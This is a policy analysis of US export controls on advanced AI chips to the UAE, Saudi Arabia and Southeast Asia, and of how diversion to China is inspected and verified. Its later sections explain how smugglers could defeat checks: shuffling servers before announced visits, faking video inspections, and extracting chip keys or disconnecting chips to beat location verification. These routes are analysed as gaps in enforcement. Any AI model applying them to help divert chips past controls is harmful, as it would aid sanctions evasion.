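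Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, testified at a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a shared view of activity on its systems. The system, which Helberg called "unprecedented", would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in violation of US export rules.

After the US and UAE governments met on March 26, the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The common operating picture may therefore not have existed yet. The department said that G42's Regulated Technology Environment, apparently the secured setting in which it keeps controlled American technology, was already operational. In the same statement, the department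 promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

If G42 completes the shared view, American officials could see misuse that an inspector counting servers would miss, such as a Chinese company renting computing time through an intermediary. But because G42 is building the view, officials would also need a way to check that it shows everything.

### License-free chips from July 2026

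On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of favored countries called A:5. BIS's Federal Register list of UAE buyers that no longer need a license for AI chips includes government agencies, G42 and Core42. It also includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

A sale to an approved buyer now works as follows:

1. The exporter checks that the final recipient and every end user in the UAE are on the list. Other state-owned companies don't qualify, even though government agencies do.
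2. It checks that no other ban applies. For example, a license is still necessary if the exporter knows of a forbidden weapons use.
3. It ships the chips, with no limit on the number.

A company that isn't on the list can ask BIS to add it. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

G42 and Core42 got stricter terms than the American companies. Their approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the American companies on the list can also use a broader exemption for sensitive goods that is not available to the two Emirati companies.

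The published rule does not make G42's approval conditional on a security plan or reporting. Such requirements may still come from the agreement between the governments or from G42's dealings with BIS. But a condition on a license normally covers only goods shipped under that license, so outsiders can't tell which safeguards apply to chips that G42 has bought since July.

Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. The list of approved end users would not necessarily have prevented that in July, because BIS did not yet restrict such rentals. The safeguard was the 2025 promise to reserve the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive,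 Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and that his company argued the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

### Deliveries and enforcement by December 2026

In May 2026 the UAE said that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more were on the way, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In late October the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still only "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

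The governments don't appear to have published a count of delivered chips. Gulf Today (2025) reported an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that 200 megawatts would run about 1,400 server racks with 72 chips each, or roughly 100,000 chips. That is nearly three times the number BIS licensed for G42 in November 2025. Unless BIS counted chips differently in the license, the rest must come from other approved buyers or from license-free purchases since July.

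There appear to have been no public reports by early December 2026 that G42 or Microsoft had broken these conditions. This is weak evidence of compliance at best, because the companies report to BIS in private and most of G42's chips had been in the country for less than a year.

The UAE also doesn't appear to have issued an export rule aimed at AI chips, as Malaysia did, or to have prosecuted anyone for diverting them. BIS praised the country in July as "a regional leader" in carrying out strategic trade controls, but didn't say how many permits the UAE had refused or how many traders it had taken to court. The safeguards therefore depend mostly on American rules and on promises by a few large companies. A small trading company in a Dubai free zone has made no such promises. Exporters still need a license to sell it chips, but the Emirati police would have to deal with anyone who got chips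 by fraud and shipped them on.

### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, with the same brief description of the conditions. Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, far more than its license allowed. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain has moved more slowly. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips, with large-scale deployment starting in mid-2027. Humain did not have to make a public break with Huawei comparable to G42's before getting its license, but it also did not get the license-free access that BIS gave G42 in July. This suggests that G42's early concessions won it little advantage in 2025 and more in 2026, although the UAE's help in the war against Iran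 probably mattered too.

### Why a few large sites are easier to protect

The best argument for the bargain is that officials know where the chips are supposed to be, whereas officials in Malaysia do not even know who the importers are. G42's first 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks at 72 chips per rack, and a small team could count those racks in a day or two. Each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so removing many of them would lower the site's power use.

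American operators make large-scale theft even harder. G42 would have to move racks out of Stargate UAE without OpenAI and Oracle noticing that their computers were missing. Both companies could face penalties in the United States if they helped with the theft.

The bargain also gave G42 a reason to comply, at least at first, because diverting a few hundred servers to China would have put future approvals for far more chips at risk. The full campus would need about 2.5 million chips, based on the Middle East Institute's estimate of 500,000 per gigawatt, and the November 2025 approval covered only 1.4% of that.

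Supporters add that refusing chips is also risky. The Trump administration has argued that blanket restrictions could push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. That risk is real for ordinary cloud services, but the argument was less convincing for G42, which had already removed its Chinese equipment to get American chips.

### Private terms and private interests

Critics can't check most of this because the detailed terms are confidential. Publishing the security plan would help anyone trying to break into the site, but the governments could publish how many chips have arrived, how often inspectors visit and what happens after a breach with little risk to security.

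The commercial interests are harder to dismiss, because few of the companies closest to the machines would profit from reporting a problem that stopped deliveries. G42 and MGX, another Emirati state-linked investor, have put money into OpenAI and xAI, both of which are on BIS's list of approved buyers. Nvidia gains from every sale.

A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later counted at least ten policy actions by the administration that benefited the UAE, and raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected this at the February hearing, saying that the critics wrongly assumed the UAE could not have got the chips otherwise, and that the United States wanted to export them anyway. He also said that, to the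 best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

No investigation has found that the investment bought the licenses, and Helberg's explanation fits the administration's general enthusiasm for selling chips. But the investment weakens the safeguards, because if BIS found a breach, it would have to recommend punishing a company whose chairman has done business with the president's family.

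### Leverage after the chips arrive

American officials can't take chips back from G42 by canceling a license, but they can refuse to approve more or put G42 on the Entity List, which would also cut off spare parts. These threats should work as long as G42 needs new equipment. Soliman notes that a better generation of AI chips soon replaces the last, so G42 will need American approval every few years if it wants to keep up.

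The July rule weakened this leverage in the short term. G42 no longer has to justify each purchase, and the April deadline gives it a reason to buy as many chips as it can before then. After the deadline, the main protection for chips already installed would be that the American companies running them could shut them down or leave.

Washington must also be willing to carry out the threat. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the July decision as a reward for military help, and BIS cited the UAE's role in the American campaign against Iran. Having granted chips partly for help in a war, the US government will find it hard to withhold them if a server goes missing. In 2010 Congress gave it the power to penalize countries that let goods through to Iran, but it never used that power. After the November 2025 approval, Middle East Eye reported that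 two former senior US officials doubted the UAE would be loyal to the US.

G42 is now looking for a way to avoid these renewals. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks and had not announced a sale by early December.

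American ownership would give US prosecutors and regulators a parent company within US jurisdiction, which is more than Microsoft's minority stake gives them. It could also remove the expiry date that has kept G42 making concessions. The effect would depend largely on whether the new owners controlled the machines and the customer list, or only held shares while the same managers in Abu Dhabi ran the company.

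## US conditions on chip access, 2025 to 2026

The UAE negotiated its access to chips individually. Four months before President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the outgoing Biden administration had offered much of the world a similar exchange on standard terms, under which a government could raise its country's limit on AI chips by promising to help protect them. The Trump administration abandoned that plan before it took effect. In November 2026 it instead imposed a license requirement on five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, whose governments had been acting against diversion for more than a year.

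### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers.

| Tier | Members | Terms for upper-tier chips |
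|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Taiwan and Japan | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE, among many others | Licenses up to a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia and Iran, among others | Licenses usually refused |

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) over the three years to the end of 2027. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications below the cap and refuse those above it. Malaysia later used TPP in its permit rule.

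According to the White House's summary of the rule, a government could double its cap, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an arrangement with the United States to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with American ones. The higher cap was the plan's incentive for governments to enforce against diversion.

Many chips would not have counted toward the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer were exempt. Large companies could also apply for advance approval, according to a summary on JD Supra. A "universal" approval let a company based in an allied country build data centers almost anywhere outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. Companies based in the middle tier could instead seek a "national" approval, which had its own limits.

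The plan had an advantage over the pressure that came before and after it, because ministers in Singapore or Malaysia could see in advance what their countries would gain by signing. It would also have given BIS a record of large sales. Megaspeed probably bought at least 9,000 servers, or 72,000 chips at eight per server. That is more than the default cap for an entire middle-tier country, so Megaspeed or its suppliers would have had to explain the purchases to BIS at some point.

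But the reward was modest. An extra 50,000 H100s would fill 6,250 servers, which draw roughly 60 megawatts before cooling. Malaysia has 1,400 megawatts of data center capacity. A government might reasonably have decided this was too little to justify adopting American export controls and annoying China, especially when American cloud companies could bring in chips under their own approvals.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

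Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The agency said the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. American companies and partner governments had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

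The complaint about second-tier status was fair. Switzerland, Poland and Portugal were in the same tier as Malaysia, and none of those three was a known route for chips to China. But the administration dropped the whole rule, and with it withdrew the only standing offer of more chips to governments that helped with enforcement.

The Trump administration preferred to make deals one country at a time, and the first came two days later in Abu Dhabi. Under the reported terms, G42 alone would have received 100,000 chips a year, as many as the Diffusion Rule's doubled cap would have allowed the UAE over three years.

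BIS left the text of the rule in its regulations for another 18 months. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the unfinished repeal led to exporters' later doubts about sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

### The draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand

In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to require licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. The draft would also have formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Companies based in the United States and some friendly countries could have kept shipping without a license for a few months.

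BIS did not issue the draft, and Malaysia announced its export permit about ten days after the report. The threat probably contributed to Malaysia's decision, although American officials had been pressing Malaysia since March and MITI may already have been preparing the permit. If Malaysia hoped to avoid a license requirement altogether, it got only a 16-month delay. Thailand got the same delay, so the permit may not have been the reason for it.

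### Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia made a much broader promise on October 26, 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. The agreement's export control clause committed Malaysia to align with unilateral US controls and ensure that its companies did not "backfill or undermine" them. Backfilling means selling customers what US companies are forbidden to sell them.

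Taken literally, the clause would have reversed Malaysia's position that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It could also have broadened Malaysia's permit requirement, which legally covers only chips that an exporter suspects are linked to weapons. To align with American controls, Malaysia would have needed to cover ordinary sales to Chinese AI companies as well.

However, the clause does not appear to bind Malaysia. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. They had not done so by February 20, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had used to impose tariffs did not authorize them. The main concession Malaysia had obtained in return for its promises was a 19% rate on those tariffs. On November 13, 2026, MITI repeated that Malaysia does not enforce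 unilateral controls. It is unlikely to have said this if it considered itself bound by the clause.

By contrast, months after the Supreme Court's ruling, Taiwan's economy minister cited commitments in Taiwan's own trade agreement as a reason for matching American chip controls. A trade agreement can therefore lead to local enforcement, but enforcement in Taiwan still depends on the ministry finishing its new controls.

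### Licenses for five more countries

On November 16, 2026, BIS released the rule it had threatened in 2025, which now covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on November 19. Suppliers need a license to export or re-export advanced chips to any of the five, or to transfer them between parties inside one. BIS says the countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Its summary of the rule gives this one reason for all five.

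The seller of the server with eight B300 chips in the earlier example must now apply for a license even if the buyer is a genuine Malaysian company, and BIS can investigate the buyer before the server leaves the factory. If the Malaysian company later sells the server to another company nearby, that sale can need a license too. A buyer can still lie on the application, but it now has to deceive BIS as well as the supplier.

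The license requirement does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. The supplier must report these sales, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data center in Johor, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to wait for a license. The exemption makes some sense as enforcement, because American prosecutors can reach the parent company. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage unrelated to how well Malaysia polices its ports.

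The rule has several deadlines:

- **Shipments already on their way.** Suppliers had 30 days from November 19 to complete deliveries that met certain conditions.
- **Comments.** Companies and governments can send BIS their objections until January 19, 2027.
- **Data centers already serving Chinese companies.** Those above the size threshold have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Ordinary sales to the five countries have no such grace period.

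A separate control, which applies worldwide, requires suppliers to get a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, and it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Linked data centers count together, according to Morrison Foerster, so operators can't avoid the control by splitting the work between sites. Changing a data center's use to serve Chinese customers after the chips have arrived also requires a license. BIS will judge applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

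### How governments and companies responded

Singapore responded cautiously at first, with two ministries saying they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). On November 17, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). He thought Singapore could manage losing some transshipment business. His government worried more about the chips that companies and data centers in the country use.

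The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, on the day Wong spoke, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for such access.

*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government had been "prepared" and did not want the country to be a hub for sending such goods to China. Bhaopichitr promised closer scrutiny of companies, "especially data centers". Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment.

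Malaysia wanted clarification, and by December 1 its trade minister was asking Washington for the importers' names. Brazil received much less attention. Ang described the license requirement as covering four Southeast Asian countries and left Brazil out.

Companies said little at first. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center operator Digital Realty, said it was "still an interim rule". The law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients to consider commenting on the rule, particularly on the data center threshold and how BIS adds sites together. The firm also called some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "contestable". If those statements expose past business to penalties, they could worry operators more than the license requirement.

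The rule was popular with Republican critics of China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it showed America was serious about closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

### Whether cooperation earned better treatment

The record up to November 2026 does not show that governments that had done more enforcement received better terms from Washington. They should have if Washington had wanted to reward enforcement.

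| Government | Action against diversion | US treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Charged five people and six companies; assisted the June 2025 check on Megaspeed | License required |
| Malaysia | Introduced an export permit; seized 102 servers | License required |
| Indonesia | Raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary during an inquiry that the FBI had requested | License required |
| Thailand | Promised closer scrutiny after the rule came out | License required |
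| Taiwan | Indicted nine people and stopped 56 servers, but had not made chip exports to China a crime | No new country-wide requirement |
| UAE | No known prosecutions over AI chips; G42 accepted security conditions | License-free access for approved buyers |

Despite their prosecutions and seizures, Singapore and Malaysia got the same terms as Thailand. The UAE, which had no comparable criminal cases, got better terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) linked these terms to the AI framework that the US and the UAE had agreed in May 2025, so the UAE was rewarded for a deal on chips and investment, and probably for its help in the war with Iran. Taiwan has a different kind of protection, because American companies depend on its factories.

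BIS could reply that it was measuring the risk of diversion rather than each government's effort to prevent it. About half of Malaysia's data center capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market, and the government does not know who imports the chips. Singapore had secured no convictions in the Aperia case and had let Alice Huang leave. A cooperative government can still have a serious diversion problem, and Washington should not ignore that problem out of gratitude for the cooperation.

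The argument is stronger for Malaysia than for Singapore, where only about 1% of Nvidia's sales physically arrive. Servers billed to a Singapore company but delivered to Malaysia would need a license for Malaysia anyway. The requirement for Singapore still has some use. Prosecutors say Aperia obtained servers by naming its own companies in Singapore as the end users, and under the new rule Dell would have needed a license to make that sale.

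Judging countries by risk could, however, discourage them from publicizing enforcement. Singapore's charges and Malaysia's seizures are some of the best public evidence that servers pass through those countries, and a government that investigates nobody produces no such evidence. If officials come to believe that each case they announce makes a license requirement more likely, they may prefer to deal with the next one quietly.

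It is also doubtful that anyone in Washington weighed the five governments' records carefully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule days after the Huang scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough, and Trump was on his way to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS also skipped the usual notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026), so the five governments had no formal chance to make their case.

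### Possible ways out

According to BIS's summary, the commerce secretary can add a country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Commerce will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it threatens them with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The summary gives no procedure or conditions for removing a country from the list.

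The 2007 proposal on diversion and the 2010 law on Iran both gave governments some idea of what they had to fix. The phrase "higher-than-normal risk" gives Malaysia's trade ministry much less guidance. It leaves unclear, for example, whether an import register would be enough, or whether 20 convictions would be.

For now, a buyer in one of the five countries can apply for a license, and a company can avoid the requirement by coming under American ownership. A government's own enforcement counts for little in either case. BIS could change that without amending the rule by approving applications faster where local officials have verified the buyer.

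Singapore's talks with Kessler are the most promising opening for a government. The two sides could borrow from the UAE's arrangement and draw up a list of approved buyers, which would suit Singapore because most of the chips that reach it go to large companies and the state. Malaysia would find this harder because it would first have to identify its buyers, and a large share of their business comes from the Chinese customers that Washington is trying to cut off.

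## Inspecting AI data centers abroad

A list of approved buyers prevents diversion only if the chips stay with those buyers, so someone has to check. BIS relies mainly on end-use checks, in which American officials visit the buyer. A good check can establish that a server was in its rack on the day of the visit, but it is much weaker evidence of where the server was the following week or who was using it over the internet.

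### How an end-use check works

BIS usually starts from a shipment, a license application or a buyer that looks odd. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that the agency's May 2025 guidance on diversion included warning signs specific to data centers and companies that rent out computing power. The Megaspeed inquiry began with suspicious activity, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026).

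A check after delivery then goes roughly like this:

1. A BIS export control officer based at a US embassy or consulate, or an agent sent from the United States, asks the company for a visit. In China the request has to go through the commerce ministry.
2. The officials collect records of what the suppliers shipped, ideally with the serial number of every server.
3. At the site they look for those servers, compare the numbers and ask how the company uses the machines and whether it has sold or lent any.
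4. They report what they could confirm. BIS can then close the matter, investigate further or restrict the company.

The host government doesn't have to take part in an inspection, but it can stop one. The company can also refuse. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, for example, called the June 2025 check at Megaspeed voluntary.

The third step is harder than it sounds because the label on a closed server identifies the box, not the eight valuable GPUs inside. A careful inspector would ask a technician to switch the server on and read out the serial number of each GPU.

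### What happens after a refusal

If BIS can't confirm that a foreign company is a genuine and reliable buyer, it can put the company on the Unverified List. Suppliers then can't use license exceptions for that company, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that don't require a license. The listing is more a warning than a ban, and is much milder than being put on the Entity List.

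Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the timetable BIS set in October 2022 for cases where a host government prevents a check. If the check hasn't happened 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

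The law firm Hughes Hubbard links the change to China's reported refusals to schedule checks on time. According to an article on JD Supra, BIS put 31 Chinese organizations, including the memory chip maker YMTC, on the Unverified List the same day. A company can be put on either list without having done anything wrong. The amended rule, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes "a sustained lack of cooperation by a host government authority" as possibly outside the company's control.

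That is unfair to a company whose ministry won't respond, but it gives the company a reason to lobby the ministry. It seems to have worked, at least at first. Two months later, BIS head Alan Estevez described a "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

The timetable is slow for AI servers because two 60-day periods give an operator four months to empty a building, although BIS can act sooner if it has other evidence against the company. BIS has also listed companies for evading checks. Export Compliance Daily reports that evasion was one of the reasons for a round of 26 additions in China, Egypt, Pakistan and the UAE.

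### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 took place before shipment.

Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks, or some 1,620. BIS lists eleven overseas positions. If all were filled, officers averaged nearly 150 checks each that year, or about three a week. The Singapore office also covers Malaysia and Australia. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects once would take most of an average officer's year.

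The same officers also have to look for aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else under US export controls. BIS doesn't appear to publish how many checks take place at AI data centers. This makes it hard to judge whether the total number of checks is adequate, because a few visits to large data centers could matter more than hundreds to small importers.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. For 2026, BIS asked for $239 million for defense-related work, about $122 million more than Congress had approved for 2024. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency promised to use the money to significantly increase overseas enforcement. Still, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new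 export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" for following chips through many countries and companies.

### Data centers approved in advance

BIS can avoid some disputes over access by agreeing on terms before it allows shipments. Under its validated end-user program, the agency approves a foreign site once, and suppliers can then send certain goods there without applying for a license each time. In return, the site's operator agrees to keep records and let American officials review them and visit the site.

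BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024. The host country had to promise that technology received under it would be "safe and secure", Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Three months later, the AI Diffusion Rule also required applicants for its "national" approval to be able to verify that their chips had not left the destination country, as a policy paper on rebuilding.tech explains. BIS named location checks as one way to do this. Some of the rule's basic security duties were not due to start until January 15, 2026, according to JD Supra, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule well before then.

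The July 2026 list of approved buyers in the UAE serves much the same purpose, but has no published requirement to prove where the chips are.

The older program still exists, but approval under it is not permanent. BIS removed three Chinese facilities from it at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In its annual report, BIS justifies closing the program to foreign-owned chip plants in China as a way to control their capacity and technology, so a clean inspection record would not necessarily have kept them in it.

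### What a sample of 20 servers can show

Suppose a data center declares 1,000 servers, and inspectors choose 20 at random and look for them. If *m* of the *N* declared servers are missing and the inspectors look for *n*, the chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* servers out of *N*, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen server is present. If 100 of 1,000 servers are missing, the first one chosen has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being present, the second 899 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the chances for all 20 chosen servers gives about 12%, so the chance of finding at least one missing server is about 88%.

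| Servers missing out of 1,000 | Chance of finding a gap with 20 checked | With 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 10% | About 41% |
| 20 | About one third | About 88% |
| 100 | About 88% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors who look for a sample of 20 servers are therefore reasonably likely to notice if a tenth of a data center's servers are gone, but they could easily miss small, gradual losses. If 20 servers were missing, two out of three such inspections would miss the loss, which would be worth about US$8 million at the average value of the servers Malaysia seized in October 2026. Inspectors would need to look for about 140 servers to have a 95% chance of noticing it.

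All of this assumes that the inspectors choose from the supplier's list of serial numbers. If they pick machines from the racks instead, they can't discover a missing one, because every machine they pick will be there. Counting all the machines in the room also helps, and takes much less time than reading serial numbers.

A missing server may be away for repair, or the company may have sold it lawfully to a neighbor, so inspectors still need the paperwork to tell whether it was diverted.

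### What changes before and after the visit

Even if inspectors count all 1,000 servers correctly, they confirm only that the servers were there that day. The owner could ship 100 of them the next morning, and BIS might not return for years.

If inspectors give advance notice, a company with two sites could drive servers from one to the other before each visit. Inspectors who only count servers would miss this, but those with a separate list of serial numbers for each site should notice it, unless someone has also changed the labels. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, therefore argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This is difficult when inspectors need an invitation to visit.

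Inspectors cannot tell who is using servers by counting them, because a Chinese company can rent every machine in a Malaysian data hall without any change to the hardware. Who uses the servers has mattered legally since BIS began to control such rentals in November 2026. To find out, inspectors would need contracts, payment records and logs of how much each customer used. They would also have to work out who owns the customers.

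### Other ways to keep track of servers

Several methods could fill in the time between visits, but someone trying to hide a server has a way around each of them.

| Method | Best use | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit by officials | Confirming that particular servers are present | Bring servers back before an announced visit |
| Supplier's own audit | Checking that a site can run what it orders | Get help from an employee who wants the sale |
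| Serial-number register | Finding the last known owner | Sell without reporting it |
| Power and network data | Noticing a large removal | Run other equipment in its place |
| Location check through the chip | Noticing that a chip has moved far away or gone silent | Tamper with the chip or its software |

Audits by suppliers are useful because suppliers know their products and can refuse further orders. But Taiwanese prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager vouched for a site that could not have powered the servers, so a supplier's assurance is not enough on its own.

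A register of chips would help inspectors most, because without one they don't know what to look for. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested in June of that year that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner. The license requirement of November 2026 should give BIS much of this information for five countries, but not for servers that arrived earlier.

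Power data takes little extra work to collect because operators already track power use and temperature for each GPU, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act. At about 14 kilowatts a server, 1,000 busy servers draw 14 megawatts before cooling. Removing 100 servers would lower that by 10%, which an auditor could spot, but removing 20 would lower it by only 2%, which would look like a small dip in workload.

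Video inspections are another cheap option, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that companies could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

### How a chip can prove where it is

The leading proposal for checking a chip's location uses response times. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond must have come from less than 100 kilometers away.

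Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border. A reply from southern China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds, and no software can shorten that time. A fast reply can therefore confirm that the chip is nearby. A slow reply can only raise suspicion that the chip is far away, because network congestion could also cause the delay.

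CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, compared the options on criteria including accuracy, security and ease of repetition. It judged these timed checks, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible approach. It also recommended that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner, and that a certified third party run the landmark servers.

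CSET expected location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thought the checks' shortcomings had received too little attention. Its best estimate of their accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data center in Johor from another. The checks also can't identify who is using a chip. IAPS adds that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when authorities seized the servers in Kuala Lumpur and Keelung.

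Someone who has the chip in hand might also extract its secret key and put it in a machine that answers from the permitted country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but the method would have to work for hundreds of thousands of chips.

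A smuggler could more simply disconnect the chip, which would probably still work in China because a location check does not disable it. But if officials keep a register, they will know which chip has stopped responding and whom to ask about it. I would not expect this to catch many smugglers in the act. Its value is in identifying the buyers who should get no more chips.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

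On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. The first phase of Stargate UAE would hold about that many. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers itself.

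Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that decline. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the older H100 and H200. The announced requirement would not cover a trader who buys servers and never rents them out.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July text from the House Rules Committee, would allow periodic site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, timed location checks, or another mechanism the commerce secretary approves. Rehman points out that the March 2026 version still lets the department choose, so the law might lead only to scheduled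 visits.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. It was not yet law on December 4, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

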